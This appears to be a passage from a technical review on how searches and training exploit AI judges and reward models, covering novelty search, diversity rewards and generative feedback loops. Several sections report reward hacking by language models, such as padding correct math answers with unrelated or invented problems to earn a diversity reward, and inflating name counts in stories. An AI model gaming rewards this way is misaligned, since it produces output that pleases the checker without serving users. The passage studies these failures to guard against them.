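The problem persists without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a reward model. With GPT-4 used in place of human raters, the formula for the decline in quality under reinforcement learning still fitted the results well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of several features the training could exploit.

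### From fooling images to innovation engines

The experiments so far selected only for a high score. An archive search looks for a high score in every category, which gives it many more places to find the judge's mistakes.

In an early example, *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) evolved images against a classifier trained to name the objects in photographs, and kept the highest-scoring image for each category. The classifier confidently labeled images that people could not recognize. Some looked like static, and it labeled one pattern of black and yellow stripes a school bus.

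In the same year, the same three researchers used a similar archive and classifier for what they called an Innovation Engine, meant to invent new kinds of images. This time many of the results did look like what the classifier labeled them as.

The way the program draws explains part of the difference. A search that sets each pixel separately can produce static. The Innovation Engine drew its images with small networks that tend to produce smooth shapes, symmetry and repetition, which are common in real objects. But the school-bus stripes also came from a network of this kind, so the drawing method can't be the whole explanation.

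The classifier only had to tell a school bus from its other categories, and stripes were enough for that. In other categories, the easiest way to get a high score probably involved the shape of the whole object, so the image became recognizable. Which images were presented may also have mattered, because one paper was about the classifier's failures and the other about its creative use. Either way, recognizable results don't show that the judge is hard to fool, because a generator that happens to draw sensible shapes may not produce the images that the judge gets wrong.

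### Human ratings of an archive search

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used language models as generators, which write fluent text by default, much as the small networks draw regular shapes. To check the judge, the researchers took five texts from each of 28 experiments and had two people rate each text from 1 to 5, giving 280 ratings. The two ratings of a text differed by 0.9 points on average.

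These ratings tracked the judge's scores overall but not among the highest-scoring texts. The search still replaces a story that scores 0.996 with one that scores 0.999 in the same cell, so it may be discarding stories over score differences that don't reflect readers' judgments. A designer could treat all scores above 0.995 as equal and let a person choose among those stories.

Two comparisons in the same study suggest more clearly that the search exploited the judge. In the first, the search started from either three hand-written examples or texts that the language model had written without examples. The judge's scores were about the same for both versions, but human ratings averaged 3.9 with the hand-written examples and 2.2 without them. The hand-written examples had apparently kept the search close to texts that people like.

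The second comparison replaced the judge with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. Each text's quality score was its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts ended up closely resembling the phrase. In all four matched pairs of runs, people rated this judge's results lower than the language-model judge's. With the standard search and hand-written examples, the average rating was 1.7 for the embedding model and 3.2 for the language model.

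Each of those averages comes from only five texts, but the phrase-like texts are hard to explain except as exploitation. The first comparison is more ambiguous because nobody collected human ratings during the runs. The texts may have been poor from the start without the judge detecting it.

### Correct answers with padding

A search can also exploit a reward for diversity. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give answers that were good and different from each other. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector of length 1, and a matrix L recorded the similarity of every pair. The diversity reward was log det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix. The determinant measures roughly how much space the vectors span.

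With four identical answers, the determinant is 5 and the reward is about 1.6. With four completely unrelated answers, they are 16 and about 2.8. If each correct answer also earns 1 point, making the answers unrelated adds about 1.2 points, which is more than the fourth correct answer adds.

For school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues first tried a quality reward that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add something irrelevant. When asked how many coins Gretchen had, it correctly answered 110 and then went on to a question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. Because the checker had already found the right answer, the extra text did not lower the quality reward, and it made the response look different from the others.

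Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the original question, so that text on an unrelated subject would earn less. But the reward still encouraged padding, and the model switched to padding its answers with text that seemed related. After correctly working out that a man called Bobby spent 5 hours on lunches and breaks, it made up a new problem about walking Bobby's dog.

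The padding did not appear when a reward model scored the entire response and could therefore penalize irrelevant text. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the padding occurred in either case, and they trained only one small model on these problems. Their result is good evidence that a judge should score everything the search can change. It doesn't show that judging the whole response is safe, since reward models have other weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers.

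How the program combines similarities also matters. Chen and colleagues trained a model by rewarding the average distance between pairs of answers. When asked 100 times to recommend a city, it chose New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times. Training with the determinant instead produced eleven different cities.

An average distance can be higher for a set with fewer different answers. If distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, two pairs of identical answers whose vectors point in opposite directions have an average distance of 1.33. Four completely unrelated answers have an average of only 1, although they include twice as many different answers. The determinant is higher for the unrelated answers, at 16 compared with 5 for the pairs.

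### Names that make a story look original

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* found a similar problem with the names in stories. Its training method wrote ten stories for each prompt and rewarded a story for using names that the other nine did not. For each name, the program calculated the share of the other stories that also used it. It then averaged these shares over all the names in the story:

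name reward = (1 − average share)^h

In the final version, h was 5. Suppose a story has four names, two that appear in all the other stories and two that appear in none. The average share is 0.5, so the reward is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If the writer adds six minor characters with new names, the average share drops to 0.2 and the reward rises more than tenfold, to 0.33, even though the story still has the same two overused names.

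After training on this formula, the model used 62 different names in a group of ten stories, up from 28. The researchers then capped the number of names counted in the formula at the number the original model would normally write. With a cap of four, the six extra characters in the example would add nothing to the reward, which would stay at 0.03. In the experiment, the capped version produced 26 different names per group, and repeated names fell from 4.7 to 1.5.

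Two other repairs worked less well. A penalty for unusual numbers of names still left 49 per group. Adding up the repetitions instead of averaging them reduced the total to 21, possibly because leaving out a name is an easy way to avoid repeating it.

Sixty-two names in ten stories is about six per story, which is reasonable, and the study did not ask readers to compare the versions. But more names don't make a plot or setting more original. A quality gate would not have helped much, because a story with six names can be complete, coherent and faithful to its prompt.

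### How to recognize exploitation

The defining sign of exploitation is a judge's score that rises while human ratings don't, and most of these studies collected too few ratings to detect it. If individual ratings vary by about one point, a designer needs roughly 64 independent ratings at each stage to have a good chance of noticing a half-point drop. The embedding comparison had ten ratings for each set of five texts.

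Before starting a long search, the designer can run a quicker test. The generator writes a large pool of stories, the judge picks the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and people rate the winners without knowing which is which. If the ratings peak at 100, the judge is unreliable even under mild selection. If no peak appears, the judge could still fail in the long search, since a search that builds on its own winners may go much further than selection from a fixed pool.

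A second judge not used in the search can help decide which stories people should look at first. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is a warning, but agreement is weak evidence of safety because two language models may make the same mistakes.

Features that are easy to change and shouldn't affect the score are also worth checking. Some are easy to count, such as length, the number of names and the overlap with the prompt's wording. *Optimizing the Score* describes a 2026 case in which one prompt change raised a score for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no better at identifying defects.

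When a feature like this grows, the designer can remove it and score the item again. If Gretchen's answer is just as useful to the reader without the padding but no longer earns its diversity reward, the padding was a way to exploit the reward.

Falling quality alone doesn't prove that the search is exploiting the judge. When Chen and colleagues gave diversity much more weight in their formula, the reward model's average score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. The lower score correctly reflected the loss in quality, so the problem was that the designer had asked for too much diversity.

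A judge's scores may also differ from readers' ratings because a story is unusual, even if nobody tailored the story to the judge. To check for this, the designer can ask people to rate equally novel stories chosen without using the judge's scores. If the judge overrates those stories just as much, selecting by its score did not cause the error.

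## Why novelty draws a search towards the judge's blind spots

A judge can overrate strange items even when nobody selected them for their scores. A reward for novelty can therefore cause trouble by itself, because it keeps sending the search to items the judge is likely to misjudge.

### The coverage argument

*Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes this problem in protein design. Engineers train a model on proteins that laboratories have measured, then use it to look for proteins with better properties than any of those. To find one, they have to move away from the measured proteins, but the model is least reliable there. If they trust its predictions too much, they will probably design useless proteins.

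For a bounded novelty search, the argument has four steps:

1. A judge learns from a limited set of examples and predicts human opinion best for items like them.
2. A novelty reward favours items unlike those the search already has.
3. As the search uses up the familiar items, more and more of its candidates lie far from the judge's examples.
4. The judge makes larger errors on those candidates, so it accepts more items that people would reject.

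Even a program that picked distant items at random, ignoring the judge's scores, would run into these errors.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes a similar argument about reward models, which may have to score responses whose lengths or styles were rare in their training comparisons.

### From under 1% bad items to 64%

Suppose every good item has a true value 0.2 above the acceptance threshold and every bad item has one 0.2 below it. The judge's score is the item's true value plus a random error. The error follows a bell curve and averages zero, so the judge doesn't score items too high or too low on average.

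Near the judge's data, the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. A bad item passes only if the error exceeds 0.2, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. Far from the data, the standard deviation is 0.4, so an error of 0.2 is half a standard deviation and 30.9% of bad items pass.

Suppose also that 80 of every 100 candidates near the data are good, but only 20 of every 100 far away. The first and last rows of the table show these two cases. The middle rows change one thing at a time:

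| Candidates | Standard deviation of error | Good items passed | Bad items passed | Share of passed items that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.1 | 78.2 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.4 | 55.3 | 6.2 | 10% |
| 20 good, 80 bad | 0.1 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| 20 good, 80 bad | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | **64%** |

Larger errors alone would raise the share of bad items to 10%, and a worse mix of candidates alone would raise it to 8.5%, but together they raise it to 64%. So a judge that works well on strange but mostly good items, or on bad but familiar ones, may still fail when items are both strange and mostly bad.

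The mix of 20 to 80 is invented but plausible for text. Experts in the study by Saakyan and colleagues judged only about 9% of the most novel expressions creative.

A designer might not notice the change, because the judge passes 79 of the 100 candidates near the data and 39 of the distant ones, so it seems stricter with strange items. A perfect judge would have passed only 20 of the distant candidates. The real judge also rejects about six of those 20 good items, which are the ones the search was meant to find.

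### A laboratory test with proteins

Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, measured how far a model can be trusted beyond its data. They trained models to predict antibody binding, using data on versions of a small bacterial protein with one or two mutations.

Researchers trained 100 neural networks on the same data, changing only the random numbers each network started from. The networks made very similar predictions for proteins with up to two mutations. For proteins with more mutations, their predictions diverged, and some became too extreme to be plausible.

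The researchers then used several kinds of model to design proteins with 5 to 50 mutations, and tested thousands of the designs in yeast cells. With five or ten mutations, almost all designs from the two simplest kinds of model bound antibodies better than the natural protein did. Beyond ten mutations, the success rate fell sharply. So the models were useful at up to five times the number of mutations in their data, further than a strict reading of the coverage argument might suggest.

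The more complex models failed differently. Some of their designs with 50 mutations still seemed to fold properly but no longer bound antibodies. A story judge might fail similarly, by still detecting fluent prose in stories that nobody would enjoy.

Because the models chose designs with high predicted binding, some of the failures may have come from that selection rather than from distance from the training data. A separate test avoids this problem by using almost every combination of mutations at four positions in the protein. The models were clearly less accurate on combinations of three or four mutations than on one or two. That supports the coverage argument, although those four positions were known to interact strongly, which makes them unusually hard to predict. The complex models did well on this test but were worse than the simple ones at designing proteins with five or more mutations,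 so even a test slightly beyond the training data did not show which model to trust further out.

### When the argument fails

An item's novelty is its distance from the archive, but the judge's reliability depends on how far the item is from the judge's own training data. An item can be far from the archive and still close to that data. Early in a run, for example, the archive may contain no romances, but a language-model judge has learned from a vast number of them. Later, when the archive covers most familiar kinds of story, a new item is more likely to be unfamiliar to the judge as well. The argument that novelty draws a search towards the judge's blind spots is therefore probably weak early in a run and stronger later.

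For novelty to draw a search towards the judge's blind spots, the judge's errors also have to grow with distance from its training data, and they don't always. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared language models trained with different strengths of a setting meant to keep them cautious. Stronger settings produced responses closer to a reward model's training data, yet a group of reward models disagreed more about those responses. The paper suggests that the responses had become so similar that they clustered in a region where the reward models happened to disagree.

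That result may arise partly because the paper measured distance from the average of a sample of training examples. If the examples form a ring, their average is in the empty middle, far from all of them. A designer who wants to know whether the judge has seen anything like a new item should measure the distance to the nearest examples instead.

Some judges are already unreliable on ordinary material. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's scores for how surprising human-written stories were had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.01). Distance from ordinary material can't explain this failure, and it could hardly make these scores less reliable.

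A judge may also reject too much. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) describes a language-model judge that accepted only 3 of 153 creative story plots and none of the 147 other plots. A search using this judge would throw away nearly everything good, but its archive would not fill up with bad items.

The argument applies only to judges that learn from examples. A program that checks whether a robot has left a maze is as reliable for a strange maze as for a familiar one.

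### Fifty pairs of research questions

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, looked for a blind spot in language models that judge novelty. They started from about 200,000 recent computer science papers and kept well-cited ones published in a journal or at a conference. Language models then used the gaps each paper had identified in earlier work to reconstruct the questions it had set out to answer. This gave 1,434 research questions from 746 papers. People checked a random sample of 50 questions and agreed that the papers addressed them.

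Six language models read the earlier papers behind each question and each proposed five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, addressing a gap, and non-obviousness. When the judges scored questions one at a time, both rated the best of GPT-5.5's five questions as less obvious than the authors' question in 27% of cases. When they saw the questions side by side, this rose to 49%. GPT-5.5 had the same advantage of five attempts against one in both formats.

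The researchers then picked 50 cases at random and asked two experts to compare the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one. The experts did not know which was which, and they used the same scale for non-obviousness as the judges:

| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
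| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts and the judges had opposite preferences. Expert 1's preference is far too strong to be chance, but Expert 2's, at 28 questions to 19, could be. The judges' scores presumably also decided which of GPT-5.5's five questions counted as its best. If so, the comparison included some questions that the judges had overrated, and exploitation explains part of the gap.

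The two experts agreed on only 60% of the pairs. Given how often each preferred the authors' questions, they would have agreed on about half by chance. So the study is fairly good evidence that these judges overrate the model's questions as a group, but it provides little evidence about which ones they overrate.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports much better agreement. GPT-5.1 and human annotators chose the same research proposal as more original in 72% of about 60 comparisons, excluding ties. This may be because a full proposal gives a judge more information than a single question. But as with the yes-or-no ratings of images, a shared general preference can produce agreement of this size. If two raters each favour the same source in a random 80% of comparisons, they will agree in 68% of them.

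### Narrow questions that look new

The experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues said that many of the model's questions were too narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Suppose a paper presents a method for summarizing medical records. A narrow question would be "Does the method work on longer records?", while "How can a summary show which facts are uncertain?" could start a new line of research. Both questions address a gap in the paper, so a judge that scores questions on whether they address a gap may reward them equally.

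If narrow questions stay close to the background papers, embedding distance should reveal them. Sinhahajari and colleagues tried this with two embedding models and got the opposite result. With one model, the authors' questions had an average similarity of 0.61 to a single background paper, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5.5's, so GPT-5.5's narrow questions scored as slightly more novel.

Embeddings probably didn't capture the difference because they reflect subject and wording more than how one idea depends on another. The question about uncertain facts shares its subject with the paper but doesn't need the paper's method. A question about adding an unrelated technique to that method could use many words that aren't in the paper and still propose only a small adjustment to the method.

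The judges could detect narrowness when asked about it directly. They rated the authors' question as less tied to the background paper in 82% and 90% of the 50 pairs. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness is an important part of what the novelty scores miss, and note that these ratings matched Expert 1's choices in 72% and 76% of pairs. However, always picking the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78%. The ratings matched Expert 2's choices in 46% and 50% of pairs, compared with 56% for always picking the authors' question. Narrowness may well explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions overall, but these figures don't show that it explains their choices in particular pairs.

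A further experiment is more worrying for anyone using such a judge to guide a search. The researchers removed some restrictive instructions from the question-writing prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote broader questions. On a scale from 0 to 3, where higher scores mean closer ties to the background paper, its best questions improved from 1.00 to 0.47, matching the authors' questions. But the judge's average score for originality fell from 2.39 to 1.90. A search that rewarded this score would have pushed the questions back towards narrowness.

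The experts still preferred the authors' questions to the broader questions in 62% and 56% of a new set of 50 pairs, so narrowness was probably not the only problem.

The study shows that the judges have a blind spot, but it doesn't show that distance caused it, because it did not measure how the judges' errors change with distance. For the same reason, a designer can't rely on embedding distance to detect when a search has entered such a blind spot.

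### What novelty measures detect

Two 2026 studies tested novelty measures by making changes with known effects. The first tested *GENIE*, which asks questions about a story, such as where it takes place, and compares the answers with those for 3,404 other stories. The researchers had a language model change one feature at a time in 100 stories, and separately had it paraphrase them. A measure of new content should react to a new plot and ignore a paraphrase. The table shows how much each score changed, in standard deviations:

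| Change to the story | GENIE | Embedding distance | Creativity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| New setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| New plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 |

The Creativity Index, which looks for matching word sequences in other texts, responded more to a paraphrase than to a new plot. So did embedding distance, although the study's statistical test classed its response to paraphrases as negligible. A search that used the Creativity Index could raise its novelty score by retelling one story in different words. The judge might remain reliable, since the content would hardly have changed, but readers would keep getting the same story.

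The study also tested a reward model trained on readers' preferences, which gave the edited stories lower scores. Paraphrases lost points too, so the lower scores are not clear evidence of a bias against novelty. They may have been fair, because some of the edits were awkward, such as one that retold a story in the collective voice of canned goods.

In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested ten systems that rate the novelty of research papers against three rules, or axioms. A paper's novelty score should fall if the earlier work covers more of its content, rise if that work becomes less relevant, and fall if the comparison moves to more recent work.

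The simplest test adds an exact copy of the paper to the earlier work. Two embedding measures gave the paper a lower novelty score in at least 99% of cases, and they did almost as well with a paraphrased copy. Liu and Zhai then reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them among other papers. The embedding measures passed this test in 66% and 53% of cases, compared with about half for guessing.

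Language models did not solve the problem. The novelty judge from the AI Scientist, an automated research system, passed 70% of the tests with exact copies and 50% of those with scattered claims. Another judge, RAG-Novelty, lowered its score in only 28% of cases when the earlier work included a copy of the paper. In most of the other cases, its score didn't change. A system that writes assessments instead of giving scores did much better, tracing every exact copy and about three quarters of the scattered claims in tests on 100 papers from two fields.

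The researchers also collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named work lowered the stronger embedding measure's score in only 25% of these cases. This measure uses only the nearest neighbour, and the named work typically ranked eighth. Liu and Zhai estimate that combining about 20 neighbours would have caught more than half of the cases. A nearest-neighbour score with k set to 1 is therefore likely to miss the kind of overlap that experts complain about.

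### Ideas before and after the experiment

Human judges have blind spots too. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a study with more than 100 researchers, reviewers who did not know each idea's source rated a language model's ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether those ratings held up once someone had carried out the ideas.

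They randomly assigned 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the experts' ideas to 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other researchers then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
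|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended up slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. In six of the model's projects, the researchers who carried out the ideas replaced planned human studies with automatic evaluation, which might have weakened those projects. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

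The pattern fits the coverage argument. Reviewers had years of experience with ideas from other researchers and much less with ideas from language models, and their first impressions of the researchers' ideas held up better. A simpler explanation is that a language model may just be good at describing ideas attractively, so that any reader who hadn't seen the results would overrate them.

For a bounded search, the later ratings are the better standard, because the acceptable region consists of what people would accept after examining it.

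### Are the people wrong instead?

Human ratings may be a poor standard for novelty. Grant evaluators, for example, gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. If experts undervalue new ideas, a learned judge whose scores differ from theirs could be right.

Liu and Zhai found evidence that human novelty ratings partly measure a paper's overall quality. They took papers submitted to a major machine learning conference that reviewers agreed were either very novel or not novel. These ratings matched the decision to accept or reject the paper in at least 93% of cases. Scores from RAG-Novelty, the judge that mostly ignored exact copies, correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. The correlation stayed almost the same when the researchers replaced the judge's summary of related work with one for a random paper, and it disappeared among accepted papers alone. RAG-Novelty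 had apparently matched the reviewers by detecting good papers.

The experts who compared research questions might have mixed up quality and novelty in the same way. The authors' questions came from well-cited papers, so they were probably good, and an expert could have called a question non-obvious because it was good. In that case, the experts and the judges might both have been right, but about different things. A dislike of novelty is a less likely explanation, because the experts were rating how obvious the questions were, and someone who dislikes a surprising question can still see that it is surprising.

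A judge's novelty ratings can be checked against later research, though that standard may not be neutral. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model write 200 research ideas using literature from before June 2023, then compared them with papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if it closely matched a paper that became influential, and zero if it matched nothing. Among the 100 ideas from a system that looked up earlier papers, those that a language-model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that such judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

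But a perfect judge of novelty could produce the same result. The more original an idea is, the less likely someone else is to publish it within 30 months, and Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue revolutionary ideas. The model that wrote the ideas had also learned from text up to December 2023, so it may have remembered some of the papers it seemed to predict.

The clearest evidence comes from tests in which the right answer doesn't depend on taste. If an exact copy of a paper is added to the set of earlier work, the paper is no longer new relative to that set, and a judge that leaves its novelty score unchanged is wrong. Such tests show that some judges make serious errors about novelty, but they can't show whether a strange idea is worth having.

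The right standard depends on the purpose of the search. If stories have to stay within what readers accept, the standard is the readers' considered opinion, even if their taste is conservative. When the aim is to find research ideas that work, experts may be as wrong as the judge, so someone has to test the ideas by experiment.

In some fields a program can do this. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that turns a language model's ideas about training other language models into code, runs the experiments and measures the results. Within ten rounds, an evolutionary search found methods that clearly beat standard ones. If the measurement captures what the designer wants, it is as trustworthy for a strange idea as for a familiar one. The search can then move away from earlier ideas without relying on a judge that has never seen anything like the new ones.

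## When the search settles, and when the acceptable region moves

A search can run out of new things to find even if it neither exploits its judge nor enters a blind spot. It will settle if the judge stays fixed, the acceptable region is finite and the reward for novelty shrinks as the archive fills. But people's tastes change, partly because of what the search shows them, so the acceptable region may move while the search is filling it.

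### How an archive fills up

Suppose that acceptable stories lie along a line from 0 to 1, the judge places both ends correctly, and a story's novelty is its distance to the nearest story in the archive. The search always adds the most novel story that passes, and it stops when no passing story scores at least 0.1. It starts with a story at 0, then adds stories at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, followed by four that score 0.125 each. The archive now holds nine stories, and the best remaining candidate would score 0.0625, so the search ends.

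Any bounded region described by a fixed set of features fills up like this, but it can take a long time. With eight features that each run from 0 to 1, a grid of stories spaced 0.125 apart has 9⁸ points, or about 43 million, and the archive has room for all of them. The spy-story search ran for only 2,000 cycles. So if a search that describes its items in detail stops finding new ones, it probably hasn't filled the region. The generator may be unable to write the missing stories.

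The fixed threshold of 0.1 also matters. If the search ranks its candidates instead, it accepts the most novel one even when that candidate scores 0.001, and the program keeps adding near-copies forever.

### Why the archive pushes the search to the edge

Now suppose the search starts with the most typical story, at 0.5. The archive lowers the reward for anything like what it already holds, so the first two additions are the stories farthest from the typical one, at 0 and 1, which people only just accept. More features make this worse, because more of the region is then close to an edge. With two features, in a square with sides of length 1, 19% of the area lies within 0.05 of an edge. With eight features, 57% of the region does.

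Once the acceptable region is full, the judge's errors at its edge become the main source of novelty. With nine stories in the archive, no new story between 0 and 1 can get a reward above 0.0625, but a story at 1.2 gets 0.2 if the judge wrongly passes it. The search can then build on that story and try one at 1.4. A search may therefore appear to have settled and start drifting much later, even though the judge hasn't changed. A hump-shaped reward doesn't remove this pressure, since it also gives familiar items little reward.

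Martindale (1986), in *Aesthetic Evolution*, argues that artists face a similar pressure to keep producing novel work because audiences get bored, and that art therefore becomes steadily more novel, unpredictable and complex. In this account, dreamlike content instead rises within a style and falls when a new style arrives. If that is right, artists can sometimes produce something new by changing the rules instead of pushing the old ones further, which a search with a fixed set of features cannot do.

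### Where generators go when nothing rewards novelty

In the closest experiments, models repeatedly process their own output or learn from it. These loops show what generators tend to do when nothing pushes them away from the familiar. None of the loops contains an explicit novelty reward, so they can't show where a bounded novelty search would settle.

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a text and another describe the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the text for the next picture. They ran this loop 700 times, for 100 rounds each. A novelty search had chosen very different starting texts but played no part once the loops were running. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. Across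 all the runs, the pictures converged on stock subjects such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

Hintze and colleagues count 12 of these motifs, but the number is doubtful. They ran the loops at seven levels of randomness, and their clustering method found about 15 to 20 groups at each level but only 12 across all the runs. The full collection can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. The convergence is more convincing, because it also appeared in all 16 combinations of four drawing models and four describing models.

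A 50-word description leaves out most of a picture, and the drawing model probably fills the gaps with whatever was common in its training data. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a news report on the study, Hintze also blames the training pictures. According to the report, in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another stock subject several hundred rounds later, so a researcher who stopped at round 200 would have thought those runs had settled.

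Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*. They started it from photographs or from prompts such as "a person feeling happy", and stopped each run when two successive outputs were similar enough. The people in the pictures tended to become younger, and more of them looked female, mainly in the loops about emotions. A judge that checks one picture at a time wouldn't detect this, because a picture of a happy young woman is fine on its own. The skew appears only across the whole collection, so someone has to check the collection as well as each picture.

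### Stable variety and repetition

Two equally settled loops can differ completely in variety. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, measure how far each generation of images is from the previous one and from the original images. They treat the loop as settled when both distances stop changing. A loop that only made copies of one picture would also meet this criterion, but the spread within a generation, which they also measure, would show the repetition.

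In several of the experiments, each new image model learned from the previous model's output. Models given a label for each handwritten digit kept producing readable digits, but these became more and more alike. With more varied photographs, most objects were unrecognizable within five rounds, and the images turned into simple textures and blobs of colour.

Other loops didn't settle. One that learned digits without labels was still changing after 100 generations. Another, which repeatedly turned pictures of horses into zebras and back, switched among several kinds of result. So a loop may keep changing even without a reward for novelty.

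Selecting the better outputs can slow the loss of variety when language models are trained on model-written text. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, had a language model write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. In a second version, they trained only on the 70% of passages that a larger language model scored highest for how well they conveyed information. Training on a random 70% instead made almost no difference.

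Guo and colleagues describe the slowing of the loop with a simple formula:

change in generation n = Δ₀ × e^(−λn)

Here Δ₀ is the initial size of the change and λ sets how quickly the changes shrink. The quality filter slowed convergence but did not stop it. The fitted λ was about 0.18 without the filter and 0.09 with it, so each change was about 16% smaller than the one before in the unfiltered loop and 9% smaller in the filtered loop. At those rates, the unfiltered loop would complete 95% of its change by generation 17 and the filtered loop by about generation 33.

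These rates are rough, because the experiment stopped at generation ten and some results fit the formula badly. For example, the unfiltered model increasingly wrote regular verb forms such as "wringed" for "wrung". The regularity score rose by 0.02 in the first generation and was still rising by about 0.023 per generation at the end. Under the formula, the increases should have shrunk by about four fifths by then.

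The effect of filtering on variety is clearer. By generation ten, sentence constructions in the filtered passages were as diverse as a set of about 19 equally common types, compared with 9 for the unfiltered ones. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, were among the first to disappear from the unfiltered passages. A model did the filtering, so the result doesn't show what human selection would preserve.

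Putting people in the loop doesn't guarantee variety either. In an experiment cited by both Hintze et al. and Guo et al., each person in a chain learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the chain started with, the answers converged on a straight rising line within four generations.

A novelty search would work against this narrowing, but these studies didn't test how the two effects balance. If a generator keeps producing lighthouses and the archive keeps rejecting them, the search may waste most of its cycles. An engineer who watches only the size of the archive would then think the region was full, even if most of it were still empty.

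### When people choose what the model learns from

If people do the selecting instead and their tastes never change, repeated retraining on the outputs they choose optimizes the model for those tastes, as Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) showed in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

A small example shows how this can remove variety. Suppose a model writes romances and spy stories in equal numbers. Readers see two random stories at a time and pick one, and when the two are of different kinds, they pick the romance 55% of the time. The next model learns only from the picks and copies their proportions exactly. If p is the current share of romances, the next share is:

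p + 0.1 × p(1 − p)

The share rises from 50% to 52.5% in the first round and reaches about 99% after 45 rounds, even though readers like spy stories nearly as much. By following their preference, the model has removed almost all the variety.

This result holds only if readers' tastes stay fixed, the model learns accurately from their choices, and the preferred item is there from the start, because if p is 0 it stays at 0. Outside data also changes the result. If half of the training data always came from a fixed collection with equal numbers of both kinds, the share of romances would settle at about 52.5%.

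In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) present a mathematical model in which users' preferences also change, moving slightly towards the average output after every round. Without outside data, any item with a large enough head start eventually becomes the only thing the generative model makes, and users come to prefer it.

They tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. Because the users already preferred the winning category at the start, and their preferences moved by only 1% of the remaining distance per round, the experiment shows the effect of selection much more than the effect of changing tastes.

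Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough outside data, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. Their proof requires less than a sixth of the training data to come from the model, however weak the preferences are. At the preference strength used in the experiment, the limit is about one part in ten billion. They describe their bounds as worst-case, and a test with 10% model-made data stayed close to an even mix of images. That isn't very surprising, because the other 90% came from an evenly balanced collection.

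### Boredom and fashion

In this mathematical model, people come to like what they see. Experiments on repeated exposure suggest that this is often true, but that people can also get bored.

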